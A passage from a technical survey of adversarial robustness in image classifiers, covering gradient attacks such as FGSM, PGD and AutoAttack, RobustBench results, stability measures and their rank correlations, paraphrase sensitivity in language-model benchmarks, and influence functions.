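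The researchers trained a separate network on each pair of classes in CIFAR-10, Fashion-MNIST and a selection of German traffic signs, and also tested two pretrained ImageNet networks. The attack computed the loss gradient once for each image, then tried 256 step lengths along it to find the shortest that changed the network's answer. For each image on which the attack succeeded, the researchers then tried 2,000 random perturbations and counted the image as sensitive to noise if any one of them changed the answer.

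| | CIFAR-10 | Fashion-MNIST | Traffic signs | ImageNet, ResNet50 | ImageNet, VGG19 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 95.8% | 99.4% | 98.5% | 70.8% | 66.5% |
| Fooled by the attack | 90.0% | 53.0% | 77.0% | 94.2% | 97.1% |
| Of these, sensitive to noise 2 times as large | 0.2% | 0.1% | 0.4% | – | – |
| 5 times as large | 2.6% | 13.4% | 5.1% | – | – |
| 10 times as large | 40.6% | 57.4% | 36.1% | 2.5% | 1.4% |

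These are test-set figures, and those for the three smaller collections are medians over several pairs of classes. On ImageNet, noise up to five times the size of the attack caused virtually no errors. Even the 40.6% overstates how harmful noise is, because an image counts if just one of 2,000 noise perturbations causes an error. For one cat picture that counted, 83 of the 2,000 did.

The experiments support the general claim but not the size of the effect that the flat-boundary theorem predicts. At ten times the attack's size, the theorem implies that at least one of 2,000 random draws would cross the boundary for at most about one CIFAR-10 image in 5,000. In the experiments, this happened for two images in five. The gap may arise because real boundaries are curved. The attack may also have overestimated the distance to the boundary, since it searched in only one direction. If the true distance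 were a third of the measured one, about 3% of the draws would cross even a flat boundary.

Training on noisy images did not eliminate the networks' vulnerability to attack. When Sutton and colleagues added noise as large as the whole brightness range to every pixel value in the training images, accuracy at telling birds from cats fell from 85.2% to 76.4%, and the share of images vulnerable to attack rose from 90.0% to 92.4%. For ships and trucks, that share fell from 78.0% to 61.9%, but accuracy also fell, from 95.8% to 74.6%.

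They also argue that methods which certify robustness with random noise need a number of samples that grows exponentially with n. This is right if the noise is meant to reveal weaknesses in the original network. The argument is less convincing against randomised smoothing, which certifies a vote over noisy copies of the input and does not need to find any failures.

### From one gradient step to AutoAttack

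The fast gradient sign method, which Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy published in 2015, applies the best strategy against the linear scorer to any network. It computes the gradient of the loss with respect to the input and moves every input value by the full limit in the direction that raises the loss:

$$x'=x+\varepsilon\,\mathrm{sign}\big(\nabla_x L(\theta,x,y)\big).$$

This takes one gradient computation. It finds the worst perturbation exactly for a linear function, but it can fail to find it for a network, because the gradient describes only the linear region around the starting point.

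Projected gradient descent takes many smaller steps and recomputes the gradient after each one:

1. Start at the original input, or at a random point within the limit.
2. Compute the gradient of the loss at the current point.
3. Move every value by a small step α in the direction that raises the loss.
4. Clip each value so that it stays within ε of the original and within the valid range.
5. Repeat from step 2 until the answer changes or the steps run out, then try again from another random start.

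Extra steps and starts can find harmful changes that the one-step method misses, as the hand-worked network with two hidden units illustrates. At (0.6, 0.3), its output is 0.9 and its gradient is (3, −3). Suppose that it answers "yes" when the output is positive, and that the attacker may move each input by up to 0.2. The one-step method lowers x₁ and raises x₂, reaching (0.4, 0.5), where both hidden units are off and the output is 0 rather than negative. But at (0.8, 0.5), also within the limit, the output is −0.3.

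Smaller steps from the original input don't help here. Each step lowers x₁ and raises x₂ by the same amount, so their sum stays at 0.9 and h₂ never switches on. Once x₁ equals x₂, the gradient is zero and the search stops. A random start works if it lands where x₁ + x₂ is above 1, since the gradient there leads to (0.8, 0.5). About 28% of the allowed square meets this condition, so at least one of five random starts finds the successful perturbation 81% of the time. A random point without gradient steps would succeed only about 4% of the time.

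Training against one-step attacks can produce a network that resists those attacks but fails against stronger ones. *Catastrophic Overfitting, Entropy Gap and Participation Ratio* (2025) reports results for networks trained this way on CIFAR-10. With input changes limited to 4/255, they kept 61.6% accuracy under a stronger test. With a limit of 8/255, they classified no images correctly under that test, although they classified 84.9% of unaltered images correctly.

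The stronger test was AutoAttack, which Croce and Hein published in 2020 and which *Neither Adversarial Training Nor Purification* (2026) still describes as the standard tool. It runs four attacks in order, and each one works only on the images that the earlier ones failed to fool:

1. Projected gradient descent with the cross-entropy loss and automatic step sizes.
2. The same search with a different loss, aimed at particular wrong classes.
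3. FAB, which looks for the smallest perturbation that changes the answer instead of the highest loss within a limit.
4. Square Attack, which uses no gradients. It changes square patches at random and keeps the changes that help.

The second attack's loss deals with one cause of gradient masking. In its basic form, without a chosen target class, the loss is

$$-\frac{z_y-\max_{i\ne y}z_i}{z_{(1)}-z_{(3)}},$$

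where $z_y$ is the score of the correct class, and $z_{(1)}$ and $z_{(3)}$ are the highest and third-highest scores. Scores of 5, 3 and 1, with the first class correct, give −0.5. If we multiply the last layer's weights by 100, the scores become 500, 300 and 100 and the loss is still −0.5, whereas the gradient of the cross-entropy loss would vanish in rounding.

AutoAttack doesn't require users to set step sizes or other options, so two laboratories testing the same network should get nearly the same figure. It is less useful for comparing ordinary networks, because nearly all of them fall below 10% accuracy under the attack. *Beyond Accuracy* (2025) therefore used a milder test and reached mostly the same conclusions about which training methods help.

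### What a failed attack proves

Robust accuracy measured by attacks is an upper bound on true robust accuracy, because a better attack might break some of the surviving images. Suppose that 60 of 100 images survive one attack, 55 survive another, and 50 survive both. True robust accuracy is then at most 50%, and a third attack could lower this limit but not raise it.

This is why testers combine attacks that work differently. For perturbations that may change only a few pixels, *Propose with the Gradient, Accept with the Loss* (2026) reports how many images only one of its two main attacks broke, as well as robust accuracy under both together. Running one attack for longer is not always a substitute. One CIFAR-10 network from the overfitting study kept 51.3% accuracy under 50 steps of projected gradient descent but 42.4% under AutoAttack. The true robust accuracy lies between the certified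 lower bound and the accuracy measured under attack.

Some results show that the search itself has failed:

- **A one-step attack does more damage than a multi-step one.** The longer search has the same limit and more chances, so its steps are probably badly sized or its gradients misleading.
- **A black-box attack beats a white-box one.** Knowing the weights should never make an attack weaker. Gradient masking is the usual cause.
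- **Random noise finds errors that the gradient search missed.** The linear scorer shows how unlikely this should be.
- **Accuracy stays high when the limit is very large.** With an L-infinity limit of 0.5 on a scale from 0 to 1, an attacker can turn every picture the same grey. No fixed classifier can then beat 10% on the ten equally common classes of CIFAR-10.
- **Accuracy is still falling when the steps or restarts run out.** The search has not converged, and the last figure is too high.

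*Characterizing Model Robustness via Natural Input Gradients* (2024) checked two of these. Its network's accuracy fell smoothly to 0% as the limit grew, and levelled off as the number of steps increased. Adding more attacks to AutoAttack lowered accuracy by only another 0.08 points and took over five times as much computation. In *Interpretability-Guided Test-Time Adversarial Defense* (2024), by contrast, two existing defences that act while the network is in use, CAAA and SODEF, were less accurate against black-box attacks than against white-box AutoAttack, which is a sign of masked gradients. A stronger version of AutoAttack also cut SODEF's accuracy by about nine points but hardly affected the other methods.

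A figure can pass all these checks and still be wrong. According to *Reducing information dependency does not cause training data privacy* (2026), Carlini and colleagues also call for adaptive attacks in their checklist, which a tester designs for the particular defence. A standard set of attacks cannot include these, because nobody knows in advance how the next defence will work.

### RobustBench and its best scores

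Because of this limitation, Croce and colleagues restricted which networks may enter RobustBench. A network's output must generally have non-zero gradients with respect to its input, its answers must not involve randomness, and it must not run an optimisation procedure each time it classifies an image. Defences that break these rules often make standard attacks fail without removing the harmful perturbations. Entrants must also have a public paper and share their trained weights so that the organisers can run AutoAttack themselves. The organisers mark any figure they have not reproduced as unverified.

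The rules do not catch everything. One network's developers had reported 52.4% robust accuracy, but AutoAttack found 18.5%. Running Square Attack from 30 random starts instead of one lowered the figure to 7.4%. Square Attack had already removed more than ten points after the white-box attacks had finished, which was a warning sign. AutoAttack now issues a warning whenever Square Attack removes more than 0.2 points at that stage. RobustBench also invites outsiders to submit adaptive attacks and lists the lowest accuracy anyone has found.

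The best scores are from 2024, which is also the year of the newest entry that Bunzel (2026), in *VanillaBench*, found in the ranking. All four belong to the same method, MeanSparse:

| Test | Robust accuracy | Same network, unaltered images | Best ordinary network, unaltered images |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, L-infinity 8/255 | 75.28% | 93.6% | 99.5% |
| CIFAR-10, L2 0.5 | 87.28% | 95.51% | 99.5% |
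| CIFAR-100, L-infinity 8/255 | 44.78% | 75.13% | 96.08% |
| ImageNet, L-infinity 4/255 | 62.12% | 78.80% | 91.0% |

The last column overstates how much accuracy networks lose by being made robust, because the best ordinary networks often have different designs and, on ImageNet, much more training data. Bunzel also compared each robust network with an ordinary one of the same or a similar design. In that comparison, the robust networks were less accurate on unaltered images by an average of 7.6 points for the CIFAR-10 L-infinity test and 8.5 points for ImageNet. For more than half of the CIFAR-10 networks, he used a related design because no figure existed for the exact one.

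In *MeanSparse*, Amini, Teymoorianfard and colleagues (2024) took networks that had already gone through adversarial training and added a filter before each activation function, without changing their weights. If a value lies within a set number of standard deviations of its average over the training images, the filter replaces it with that average. Otherwise, it leaves the value unchanged. The researchers argue that small variations around the average carry little information about the class, but that attackers can exploit them. The filter raised the record for accuracy under attack from 73.71% to 75.28% on CIFAR-10 and from 59.56% to 62.12% on ImageNet.

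Part of these gains could come from a less effective gradient search, because the filter's gradient is zero around the average. Amini and colleagues note this when explaining why they add the filter only after training. Square Attack partly checks for this problem, since it needs no gradients. A more direct check would be an attack that computes the gradient as if the filter passed every value through, much as Weng and colleagues did for rounding. Most of the score doesn't come from the filter, since the networks already scored 73.71% and 59.56% without it.

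### Changes of wording in language models

Text has no pixel values to adjust by a small amount. Swapping one word can leave a question's meaning intact or reverse it, and no simple norm separates the two cases. Testers of language models instead write a set of variants that should all have the same answer, such as paraphrases or different layouts. Let $c(q,v)$ be 1 if the model answers variant $v$ of question $q$ correctly and 0 if it doesn't. With $N$ questions and $K$ variants of each,

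$$\text{average}=\frac1{NK}\sum_{q}\sum_{v}c(q,v),\qquad \text{worst case}=\frac1N\sum_{q}\min_{v}c(q,v).$$

Worst-case accuracy, the counterpart of robust accuracy, is the share of questions that the model gets right in every variant. It can be much lower than accuracy on the worst single layout. If a model misses 10 of 100 questions in one layout and a different 10 in another, its accuracy is 90% on each layout but 80% in the worst case. Because testers try only a few variants, the measured figure is again an upper bound on the true worst-case accuracy.

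A model's worst-case accuracy across different wordings of a question can be lower than its average accuracy even if wording has no effect. If a model had an independent 3% chance of error on every attempt, it would get all of five attempts right 86% of the time, even if the five prompts were identical. If it always failed on the same 3% of questions, the figure would stay at 97%. To isolate the effect of wording, a tester can repeat the identical question as many times as there are variants, then compare how often the model gets every repeat right with how often it gets every variant right.

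Rewording also affects average scores. Lunardi and colleagues (2025), in *On Robustness and Reliability of Benchmark-Based Evaluation of LLMs*, paraphrased the questions of six benchmarks and tested 34 models. Scores fell significantly, but the ranking of the models stayed fairly stable. A benchmark can therefore rank models correctly while overstating how well each would do on reworded questions.

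Some of the measured sensitivity comes from the scoring method. A grader that accepts only the exact text "Paris" will mark "The capital is Paris" wrong, so a prompt that encourages full sentences lowers the score even when the answers are correct. Multiple-choice tests often compare the probabilities the model assigns to A, B, C and D as the next token. If a new layout makes the model likely to begin with "The answer is", all four letters become improbable, and comparing them may be a poor guide to the option the model would have given.

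Hua, Tang and colleagues (2025) tested this explanation in *Flaw or Artifact?*, using seven models, six benchmarks and 12 prompt templates. When they replaced rigid matching and probability scoring with another language model that judged whether each answer was correct, scores varied much less between templates and the models' ranking became more consistent. They concluded that prompt sensitivity may be due more to how models are evaluated than to a flaw in the models.

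Their result is good evidence that older comparisons of templates exaggerated the problem. It is weaker evidence about the worst case, because a model can have the same average under two templates but fail on different questions under each. A judging model can also be too lenient. If another program has to read the reply, an answer in an unexpected format is a failure even if a person would accept it.

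## Checking whether a stability measure predicts vulnerability

Thorough attacks are slow. *Fantastic Robustness Measures* (Kim, Park and colleagues, 2023) estimated that running AutoAttack on the roughly 1,300 networks it studied would take at least a year on six graphics processors. A stability measure that takes minutes to compute would be a good substitute if it ranked networks in the same order as the attack. To test such a measure, researchers compute it on many networks, attack the same networks and compare the two rankings.

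*RDI* (2025) uses the simplest check, which is to order networks by their accuracy under attack and plot the measure for each. Its proposed measure rose with accuracy. An older measure, ROBY, should have fallen as accuracy rose but often did not.

### Kendall's correlation and a reversal

A plot is hard to judge when there are hundreds of networks, so most researchers use a rank correlation. Kendall's version takes every pair of networks and checks whether the measure and the attack results put them in the same order. If $C$ pairs are in the same order, $D$ are in opposite orders and there are $n$ networks,

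$$\tau=\frac{C-D}{n(n-1)/2}.$$

The correlation is 1 if the rankings are identical and −1 if one is the reverse of the other. Without ties, a correlation of 0.6 means that both rankings put 80% of pairs in the same order.

The result can depend heavily on which networks are in the collection. Suppose two training methods produce three networks each, and the gap is the number of points by which robust accuracy drops from training images to test images:

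| Training method | Measure | Gap |
|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 7 |
| A | 2 | 8 |
| A | 3 | 9 |
| B | 4 | 1 |
| B | 5 | 2 |
| B | 6 | 3 |

Within each method, networks with a higher measure always have a larger gap, so the correlation is +1. But every B network has a higher measure and a smaller gap than every A network, so the order is reversed in all nine pairs that mix the methods. Overall, the measure and the gap give the same order in 6 pairs and opposite orders in 9, so the correlation is (6 − 9)/15 = −0.2.

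This is Simpson's paradox, in which a trend that holds within each group disappears or reverses when the groups are combined. For someone choosing between networks trained with method A, the relevant correlation is +1. The overall correlation is harder to use because it depends on the mix of A and B networks. If the collection contained only one B network, the one with values (4, 1), three pairs of networks would agree, three would disagree, and the correlation would be 0.

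In *Post-mortem on a deep learning contest*, Martin and Mahoney (2021) studied networks from a public contest on predicting ordinary test accuracy. Measures based on the scale of the weights predicted accuracy well across the whole collection but could do poorly among networks of the same depth. The reverse was true of measures based on the shape of the weight matrices' spectra.

Computing the correlation separately for each group and averaging the results avoids the paradox, but the average can hide cases where a measure fails completely. Dziugaite, Drouin and colleagues (2020, *In Search of Robust Measures of Generalization*) tested 24 measures of ordinary generalisation on more than 1.6 million pairs of experiments. Some did well on average, but for every measure there was at least one change in the experimental settings whose effect it always predicted in the wrong direction. They argue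 for scoring a measure by the setting where it does worst, and none of the 24 did better than chance by that standard.

### The choice of attack

Attack results also depend on the test. *Beyond Accuracy* ranked the same classifiers under a milder test and under AutoAttack, and the two rankings had a correlation of only 0.64. A stability measure that matched one ranking perfectly would therefore have a correlation of 0.64 with the other. Under AutoAttack, the classifiers' average robustness score fell from 0.2 to 0.04, so most scored very close together and small differences decided their order.

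How well a measure predicts vulnerability can also depend on the perturbation limit. *Alignment and Adversarial Robustness* (2025) compared robust accuracy at three limits with many other benchmark scores, including how closely a network's responses resemble people's. Some correlations changed markedly as the limit grew, so a measure is worth checking at several limits.

All the networks should also be tested with the same attack. In *Representational Geometry as a Diagnostic for Adversarial Robustness* (2026), an undefended network lost 23.2 points of accuracy to the fast gradient sign method but only 5.5 points to another attack with the same nominal limit. If each network is tested only with the attack it was trained against, the network tested with the weaker attack will look less vulnerable than it is.

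The same study shows what a rank correlation leaves out. It compared the accuracy lost to a very large one-step attack with the distance that the attack moved the internal activations:

| Network | Accuracy lost | Internal displacement |
|---|---|---|
| Undefended | 85.6 points | 0.414 |
| Trained against the other attack | 72.1 points | 0.300 |
| Trained against the one-step attack | 32.6 points | 0.206 |

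The networks are in the same order in both columns, so the rank correlation is perfect. However, the middle network achieves only about a quarter of the best network's improvement in accuracy but more than half of its improvement in displacement. A measure can therefore rank networks correctly and still give a very inaccurate estimate of how much a defence helps.

Small test sets make estimates of robust accuracy noisy. Zhang and colleagues validated their Fisher measure on 500 images with 20-step attacks, and stated that they were testing for correlation, not providing absolute rankings. With 500 images, a robust accuracy of about 50% has a standard error of 2.2 percentage points, so networks that differ by a point or two could easily be ranked in the wrong order.

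### The test on 1,344 networks

Kim and colleagues ran the largest of these tests for robustness. They trained 1,344 networks on CIFAR-10, varying eight choices:

- the architecture (three options)
- the training method: ordinary training, standard adversarial training, or one of two variants called TRADES and MART
- the number of attack steps at each step of adversarial training (one or ten)
- the optimiser, either plain gradient descent or a version that also perturbs the weights
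- the batch size (four options)
- whether to crop and flip the training images
- whether to add extra training data
- whether to stop training early

They then attacked the training and test images with ten steps of projected gradient descent at an L-infinity limit of 8/255. They mainly wanted to predict the gap between robust accuracy on the two sets, which ranged from 0 to 70 percentage points. Some networks classified every attacked training image correctly, but none exceeded 65% accuracy on attacked test images.

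The 17 measures came from five families: weight norms, margins, smoothness, flatness (how little the loss rises when the weights change) and gradient norms. Kim and colleagues computed them from the weights or the training images, and computed eight of them on attacked training images as well. In an appendix, they also compared the measures with robust accuracy on the test images. These are the overall correlations for six of them:

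| Measure | With the gap | With test robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Probability margin on attacked images | 0.79 | 0.60 |
| Path norm | 0.35 | 0.02 |
| Boundary thickness | −0.02 | 0.32 |
| Product of layer norms | −0.13 | −0.15 |
| Local Lipschitz estimate | −0.23 | −0.40 |
| Input-gradient norm | −0.42 | −0.17 |

The probability margin is the probability of the correct class minus that of the likeliest wrong one. The path norm is the sum of the network's outputs when every weight is squared and the input is all ones. Boundary thickness is measured along a straight line from an image to an attacked version of it, and is the length of the stretch where the probabilities of the two classes differ by less than a set amount. The input-gradient norm is the length of the loss gradient with respect to the image. The product of layer norms, which gives very loose Lipschitz bounds, is also almost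 useless for ranking.

No measure was reliable across settings. In one test, Kim and colleagues varied only the number of attack steps used in training. Each comparison was between just two networks, so its correlation was either +1 or −1. The correlation for the input-gradient norm averaged −0.62, which means that it had its usual negative sign in about 81% of comparisons and was positive in the other 19%. Even for the probability margin on attacked images, where the average was 0.84, the correlation was negative in about 8% of comparisons.

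Some measures correlated more strongly with the gap when the networks being compared were more alike. One was the product of the layers' Frobenius norms (the square root of the sum of a layer's squared weights). Its logarithm was roughly 50 to 100 for the smallest architecture and 140 to 200 for a larger one, so differences between them mostly reflect architecture. Among networks with the same architecture, the measure's correlation with the gap rose from 0.18 to 0.37.

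Boundary thickness correlated strongly with the gap for networks trained by standard adversarial training, but not across all training methods. The researchers who introduced the measure had compared only networks trained that way, which explains why they found it more useful.

Leaving out the networks that were weak even on their training images strengthened the correlation with the gap from −0.02 to −0.50 for boundary thickness, from 0.35 to 0.63 for the path norm and from −0.42 to −0.63 for the input-gradient norm. For the local Lipschitz estimate, the correlation weakened from −0.23 to 0.04. That measure apparently separated robust networks from undefended ones but did not help rank the robust ones by their gap.

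Kim and colleagues repeated the analysis on more than 100 networks from RobustBench, covering CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and ImageNet. Several margin measures and the input-gradient norm correlated with the gap on all three datasets. The path norm again correlated with the gap only among networks with the same architecture. On CIFAR-100, the correlation was 0.55 among such networks but only 0.09 overall.

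The main weakness of the study is that it used ten steps of projected gradient descent instead of AutoAttack. Kim and colleagues checked 30 RobustBench networks and found that the two attacks gave almost proportional gaps for all but two, which is reassuring but covers few networks. They also used projected gradient descent to compute the local Lipschitz estimate and boundary thickness. They consider this consistency an advantage, but if the search fails on a network, that network could score well on both the measures and the outcome they are meant to predict.

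### A small gap does not mean a robust network

Most of these correlations are with the gap between robustness on training images and robustness on test images, not with robustness itself. A network that resists attack on 5% of training images and 4% of test images has a gap of 1 point. One that resists attack on 90% and 55% has a gap of 35 points but is far more robust. An undefended network typically has a tiny gap because it fails under attack on almost all images in both sets.

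A measure's correlation with the gap can be misleading. Networks with larger input-gradient norms tended to have smaller gaps but also slightly lower robust accuracy on test images, so their smaller gaps are not evidence that sensitivity is good. Likewise, networks with larger margins on attacked training images tended to have larger gaps but higher test robustness.

Part of the correlation of 0.79 also follows from how the gap is defined. A network with large margins on attacked training images must have high robust accuracy on those images, and the gap is the difference between that accuracy and the robust accuracy on new images. Predicting how a network will do on new images requires predicting the second accuracy.

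Test robust accuracy was much harder to predict than the gap. Kim and colleagues fitted linear formulas that combined the loss on attacked training images with one other measure. The best formula explained 91% of the variation in the gap but only 48% of the variation in test robust accuracy. The formula that used the local Lipschitz estimate as the second measure explained 16% of the variation in test robust accuracy.

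### Ranking inputs within one network

A measure that can't compare networks may still identify the inputs on which a given network is most vulnerable. The margin is the obvious candidate. Rescaling the last layer's weights multiplies every margin by the same factor, which makes comparisons between networks unreliable but doesn't change how inputs rank within a network.

In the toy network that names the brighter side of a picture, the distance to the nearest picture with a different answer is always the margin divided by 14.9, so ranking pictures by margin gives the same order as ranking them by distance. Ngnawé, Sahoo and colleagues (2024), in *Detecting Brittle Decisions for Free*, call a network margin-consistent when these two rankings match. They proved that a threshold on the margin can perfectly separate vulnerable inputs from robust ones at every perturbation limit if and only if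 the network is margin-consistent.

They tested 32 adversarially trained networks on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100. For each of 10,000 test images, they estimated the distance with FAB, the attack in AutoAttack that searches for the smallest successful perturbation. The rank correlation between margin and distance was between 0.68 and 0.86 for 30 of the networks. The other two, both on CIFAR-10, had correlations of 0.28 and 0.43.

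For the 30 consistent networks, a margin threshold that flagged 95% of the images vulnerable at 8/255 also flagged 12% to 33% of the robust ones. For the exceptions, it flagged about 83% of the robust images, so the margin was nearly useless for detecting vulnerability. Training a small extra network to estimate the distance using the last hidden layer's activations raised the exceptions' correlations to 0.57 and 0.62. The activations evidently contained information about the distance that was missing from the margin.

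These exceptions are hard to recognise without running an attack. One had a robust accuracy of 63.9%, among the highest in the study, but robust accuracy was unrelated to margin consistency across the networks. The other came from Ding and colleagues, whose training method tries to maximise the distance directly. In the study by Kim and colleagues, one of their networks was also one of the two for which AutoAttack and projected gradient descent disagreed.

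A Lipschitz bound doesn't guarantee margin consistency either. Suppose the margin can change by at most 1 per unit of distance. An image at distance 1 from the decision boundary could have a margin of 0.9, while another at distance 2 has a margin of 0.5. Both satisfy the bound, but the margin ranks them in the wrong order. Ngnawé and colleagues suggest that consistency arises when the network roughly preserves relative distances in the directions that lead to a different answer.

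The margin takes no extra computation, so any new measure for single inputs should improve on it. *When Does Perturbation Consistency Add Information Beyond Softmax Confidence?* (2026) made this comparison for ordinary mistakes on unaltered images, using 84 trained networks. Among images with similar margins, how much the scores moved under perturbation separated right answers from wrong ones with an AUC of only 0.515, barely better than guessing. The images whose labels flipped mostly had small margins. The result may not hold for attacks, but the same comparison would be easy to run for them.

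Katende (2026), in *A Unified Matrix-Spectral Framework for Stability and Interpretability in Deep Learning*, tested a measure that looks at the Jacobian's singular values $\sigma_k$:

$$H=-\sum_k p_k\log p_k,\qquad p_k=\frac{\sigma_k}{\sum_j\sigma_j}.$$

This spectral entropy is low when one direction dominates and high when the network stretches all directions equally. For each image, Katende compared this entropy with how much the gradient of the winning score changed under small perturbations. The correlations were weak on MNIST and CIFAR, and on MNIST they varied between training runs. Katende was measuring the stability of gradient-based explanations, so the comparison doesn't directly test whether entropy predicts successful attacks.

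There are other reasons to doubt that the entropy would predict vulnerability. A penalty during training made the explanations much steadier on CIFAR-10, cutting a measure of their change under perturbation from 220 to 51, but the entropy only moved from 3.101 to 3.102. Entropy also ignores the overall size of the singular values. If we multiply the last layer's weights by ten, the average squared change in the output grows a hundredfold and the entropy stays the same. Katende's theorem therefore can't hold as stated, because it bounds the average squared change by the exponential of the entropy, times a constant that depends only on the number of outputs.

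### Effective dimensionality

Khachaturov and Mullins (2024), in *Complexity Matters*, looked for a better way to compare whole networks. They used effective dimensionality, which roughly counts how many directions in the space of weights the data have pinned down:

$$N_{\text{eff}}=\sum_i\frac{\lambda_i}{\lambda_i+z}.$$

Here the $\lambda_i$ are the eigenvalues of the Hessian, the table of second derivatives of the loss with respect to the weights, and $z$ is a positive constant. With $z=1$, eigenvalues of 100, 10 and 0.1 contribute 0.99, 0.91 and 0.09, so the effective dimensionality is about 2. (The dimension of the region of inputs that a network assigns to one class is a different quantity.)

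Networks with lower effective dimensionality generally kept a larger share of their ordinary accuracy under attack. Among adversarially trained networks, the relationship was close to linear for each of three architectures. A drop of 10 in effective dimensionality corresponded to a gain of about 5.5 points in the share of accuracy kept. The fitted line explained at least 73% of the variation, but only after Khachaturov and Mullins removed outliers, which they describe as mainly poorly trained networks. ResNets on ImageNet and VGG networks on the CIFAR collections also departed from the general trend.

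The correlation may come from the training techniques rather than from effective dimensionality itself. One technique, adversarial weight perturbation, trains a network to keep its loss low when its weights change. This should reduce the Hessian's eigenvalues almost directly, and it also improves robustness. Network size may also explain the correlation, since larger networks in the same family usually had lower effective dimensionality and were somewhat more robust. Khachaturov and Mullins say that their results don't establish a causal link and may not extend to larger models.

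### Measures that change when the network does not

A measure can also fail because it depends on details that have little to do with what the network does. Zhang and Louis (2025), in *Position*, argue that many measures of ordinary generalisation are fragile in this way. They trained a ResNet-50 on pictures of clothes and changed only the optimiser or its learning rate. The test error barely changed, but the path norm, which started near 10⁵ with gradient descent, was near 0.1 with Adam, a popular alternative. Cutting Adam's learning rate tenfold brought the path norm back above 10⁵.

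They propose several tests for such problems, but not all of them apply to robustness, because two networks with the same test error can differ greatly under attack.

**Rescaling the weights** is a test that applies fully here too. In networks with normalisation layers, multiplying the weights by a constant often leaves every output unchanged. Zhang and Louis prove that a suitable training schedule can make the weights larger at every step without changing the function the network computes. Any change in the stability measure under such rescaling is therefore an error, as it is for node strength.

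Effective dimensionality fails a simple version of this test. For example, a network with one hidden unit can compute $w_2\,\mathrm{ReLU}(w_1x)$ and exactly fit a single training example with $x=1$. If the loss is half the squared error, the Hessian's only non-zero eigenvalue is $w_1^2+w_2^2$. Changing $(w_1, w_2)$ from (1, 1) to (10, 0.1) leaves the output the same for every input but raises the eigenvalue from 2 to about 100. With $z=1$, the effective dimensionality rises from 0.67 to 0.99.

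**Changing the optimiser or learning rate** may change how robust a network actually is, so this test needs a different control. Zhang and Louis look for measures that change while test error stays the same. The equivalent test for robustness is to attack each network and check whether the measure differs between networks with the same robust accuracy.

The check based on **continuing to train after the network fits all its data** needs the same correction. Patel and Montúfar saw robustness rise late in training, so a good robustness measure may have to keep changing at this stage, but Zhang and Louis treat a measure that keeps drifting then as suspect.

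**Changing the data** can also test whether a measure predicts vulnerability, if one compares the measure with attack results on each data set. Zhang and Louis found that a well-regarded measure gave nearly identical values for MNIST, clothes and CIFAR-10, although the test errors clearly differed. The Fisher eigenvalue failed in a similar way on chest X-rays and ImageNet pictures.

Zhang and Louis recommend developing measures that depend on the function a network computes rather than on its particular weights. Their example tracks the difficulty of the data well, but it uses only the architecture and the training data. It would therefore give the same score to an ordinary network and an adversarially trained one if both had the same architecture and original training data.

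Stability alone doesn't show that a measure predicts vulnerability, either. The number of weights in a network passes the test of changing the optimiser, because training doesn't alter it. But in the study by Kim and colleagues, its correlation was −0.03 with the gap and 0.02 with test robust accuracy.

### What each measure can rank

The safest rule is to use a measure only for the kind of comparison in which it has worked:

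| Measure | Reasonable use | Where it fails |
|---|---|---|
| Score margin | Ranking inputs to one adversarially trained network, after a check for margin consistency | Comparing networks |
| Local Lipschitz estimate | Rough sorting of a mixed collection by robust accuracy, with about 70% of pairs in the right order | Ranking robust networks by their gap |
| Input-gradient norm | Ranking adversarially trained networks by their gap | Ranking networks by robust accuracy |
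| Weight norms | Ranking networks of one architecture by their gap, with the same optimiser and learning rate | Comparing architectures or optimisers |
| Boundary thickness | Ranking networks by their gap after standard adversarial training | Comparing training methods |
| Effective dimensionality | Tentative comparison of training techniques on one architecture | Comparing architectures, or networks with rescaled weights |
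| Spectral entropy of the Jacobian | None established | Ranking single inputs by the stability of their explanations |

These measures can reduce the number of attacks needed, but none can replace attacks entirely. Ngnawé and colleagues found that they could estimate a margin-consistent network's robust accuracy on the whole test set by attacking only a small subset of the images.

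## Measuring how far training data can alter a network

The attacks and stability measures described so far apply to a network whose weights stay fixed. Changing the training data produces a different network, so measuring the effect requires comparing the original network with one trained on the changed data. Training that second network often takes too much compute, so much of the research focuses on predicting how it would behave.

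### The influence of one example

One step of gradient descent on a training example $z$ changes the weights by $-\eta\nabla_\theta L(z)$, where $\eta$ is the step size. The loss on another input $t$ then changes by about

$$-\eta\,\nabla_\theta L(t)^{\top}\,\nabla_\theta L(z).$$

A step on $z$ also lowers the loss on $t$ if the two gradients point in similar directions, but barely changes it if they are perpendicular.

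Later steps on other examples may undo this change or build on it. To find out how much $z$ matters to the finished network, one could retrain without it, but checking every example in a set of a million would take a million training runs. Influence functions, a tool from robust statistics, estimate the result without any retraining. Koh and Liang (2017), in *Understanding Black-box Predictions via Influence Functions*, adapted them to modern machine learning. For a network with weights $\theta$ and $n$ training examples, the estimates are

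$$\theta_{-z}-\theta\approx\frac1n H^{-1}\nabla_\theta L(z),\qquad L_{-z}(t)-L(t)\approx\frac1n\,\nabla_\theta L(t)^{\top}H^{-1}\nabla_\theta L(z),$$

where the subscript $-z$ marks the network trained without $z$, and $H$ is the Hessian of the average training loss. At a minimum of that loss, the pulls of all the examples on the weights cancel out. Removing $z$ leaves a small net pull, and the weights move until the curvature of the loss balances it.

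Suppose a model has a single weight $w$, outputs $w$ whatever the input, and learns from the numbers 1, 2 and 6 with the loss $\tfrac12(w-x)^2$. Training sets $w$ to the average, 3, and the Hessian is 1. The gradient for the example 6 is 3 − 6 = −3, so the formula predicts that removing it will change $w$ by −3/3 = −1, to 2. Retraining on 1 and 2 gives their average, 1.5, so the true change is −1.5. The two differ because the formula divides by the number of examples before the removal, 3, instead of the number after it, 2. This difference hardly matters with a thousand examples.

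The prediction for the loss is worse. On a test value of 2, the loss is 0.5 and its gradient is 1, so the formula predicts that the loss will fall by 1, to −0.5. A squared error can't be negative, and the true loss after retraining is 0.125. Removing a third of the data is too large a change for a straight-line approximation.

Flat losses cause a different problem, because the formula divides by the Hessian. If the Hessian were 0.001 instead of 1, the predicted change in $w$ would be a thousand times as large, and if it were 0, there would be no prediction. Researchers usually add a small constant, called damping, to the Hessian to keep the divisor away from zero. Damping of 0.01 shrinks the estimate for a Hessian of 0.001 to an eleventh of its undamped size, so the estimate depends heavily on a constant the researcher chose.

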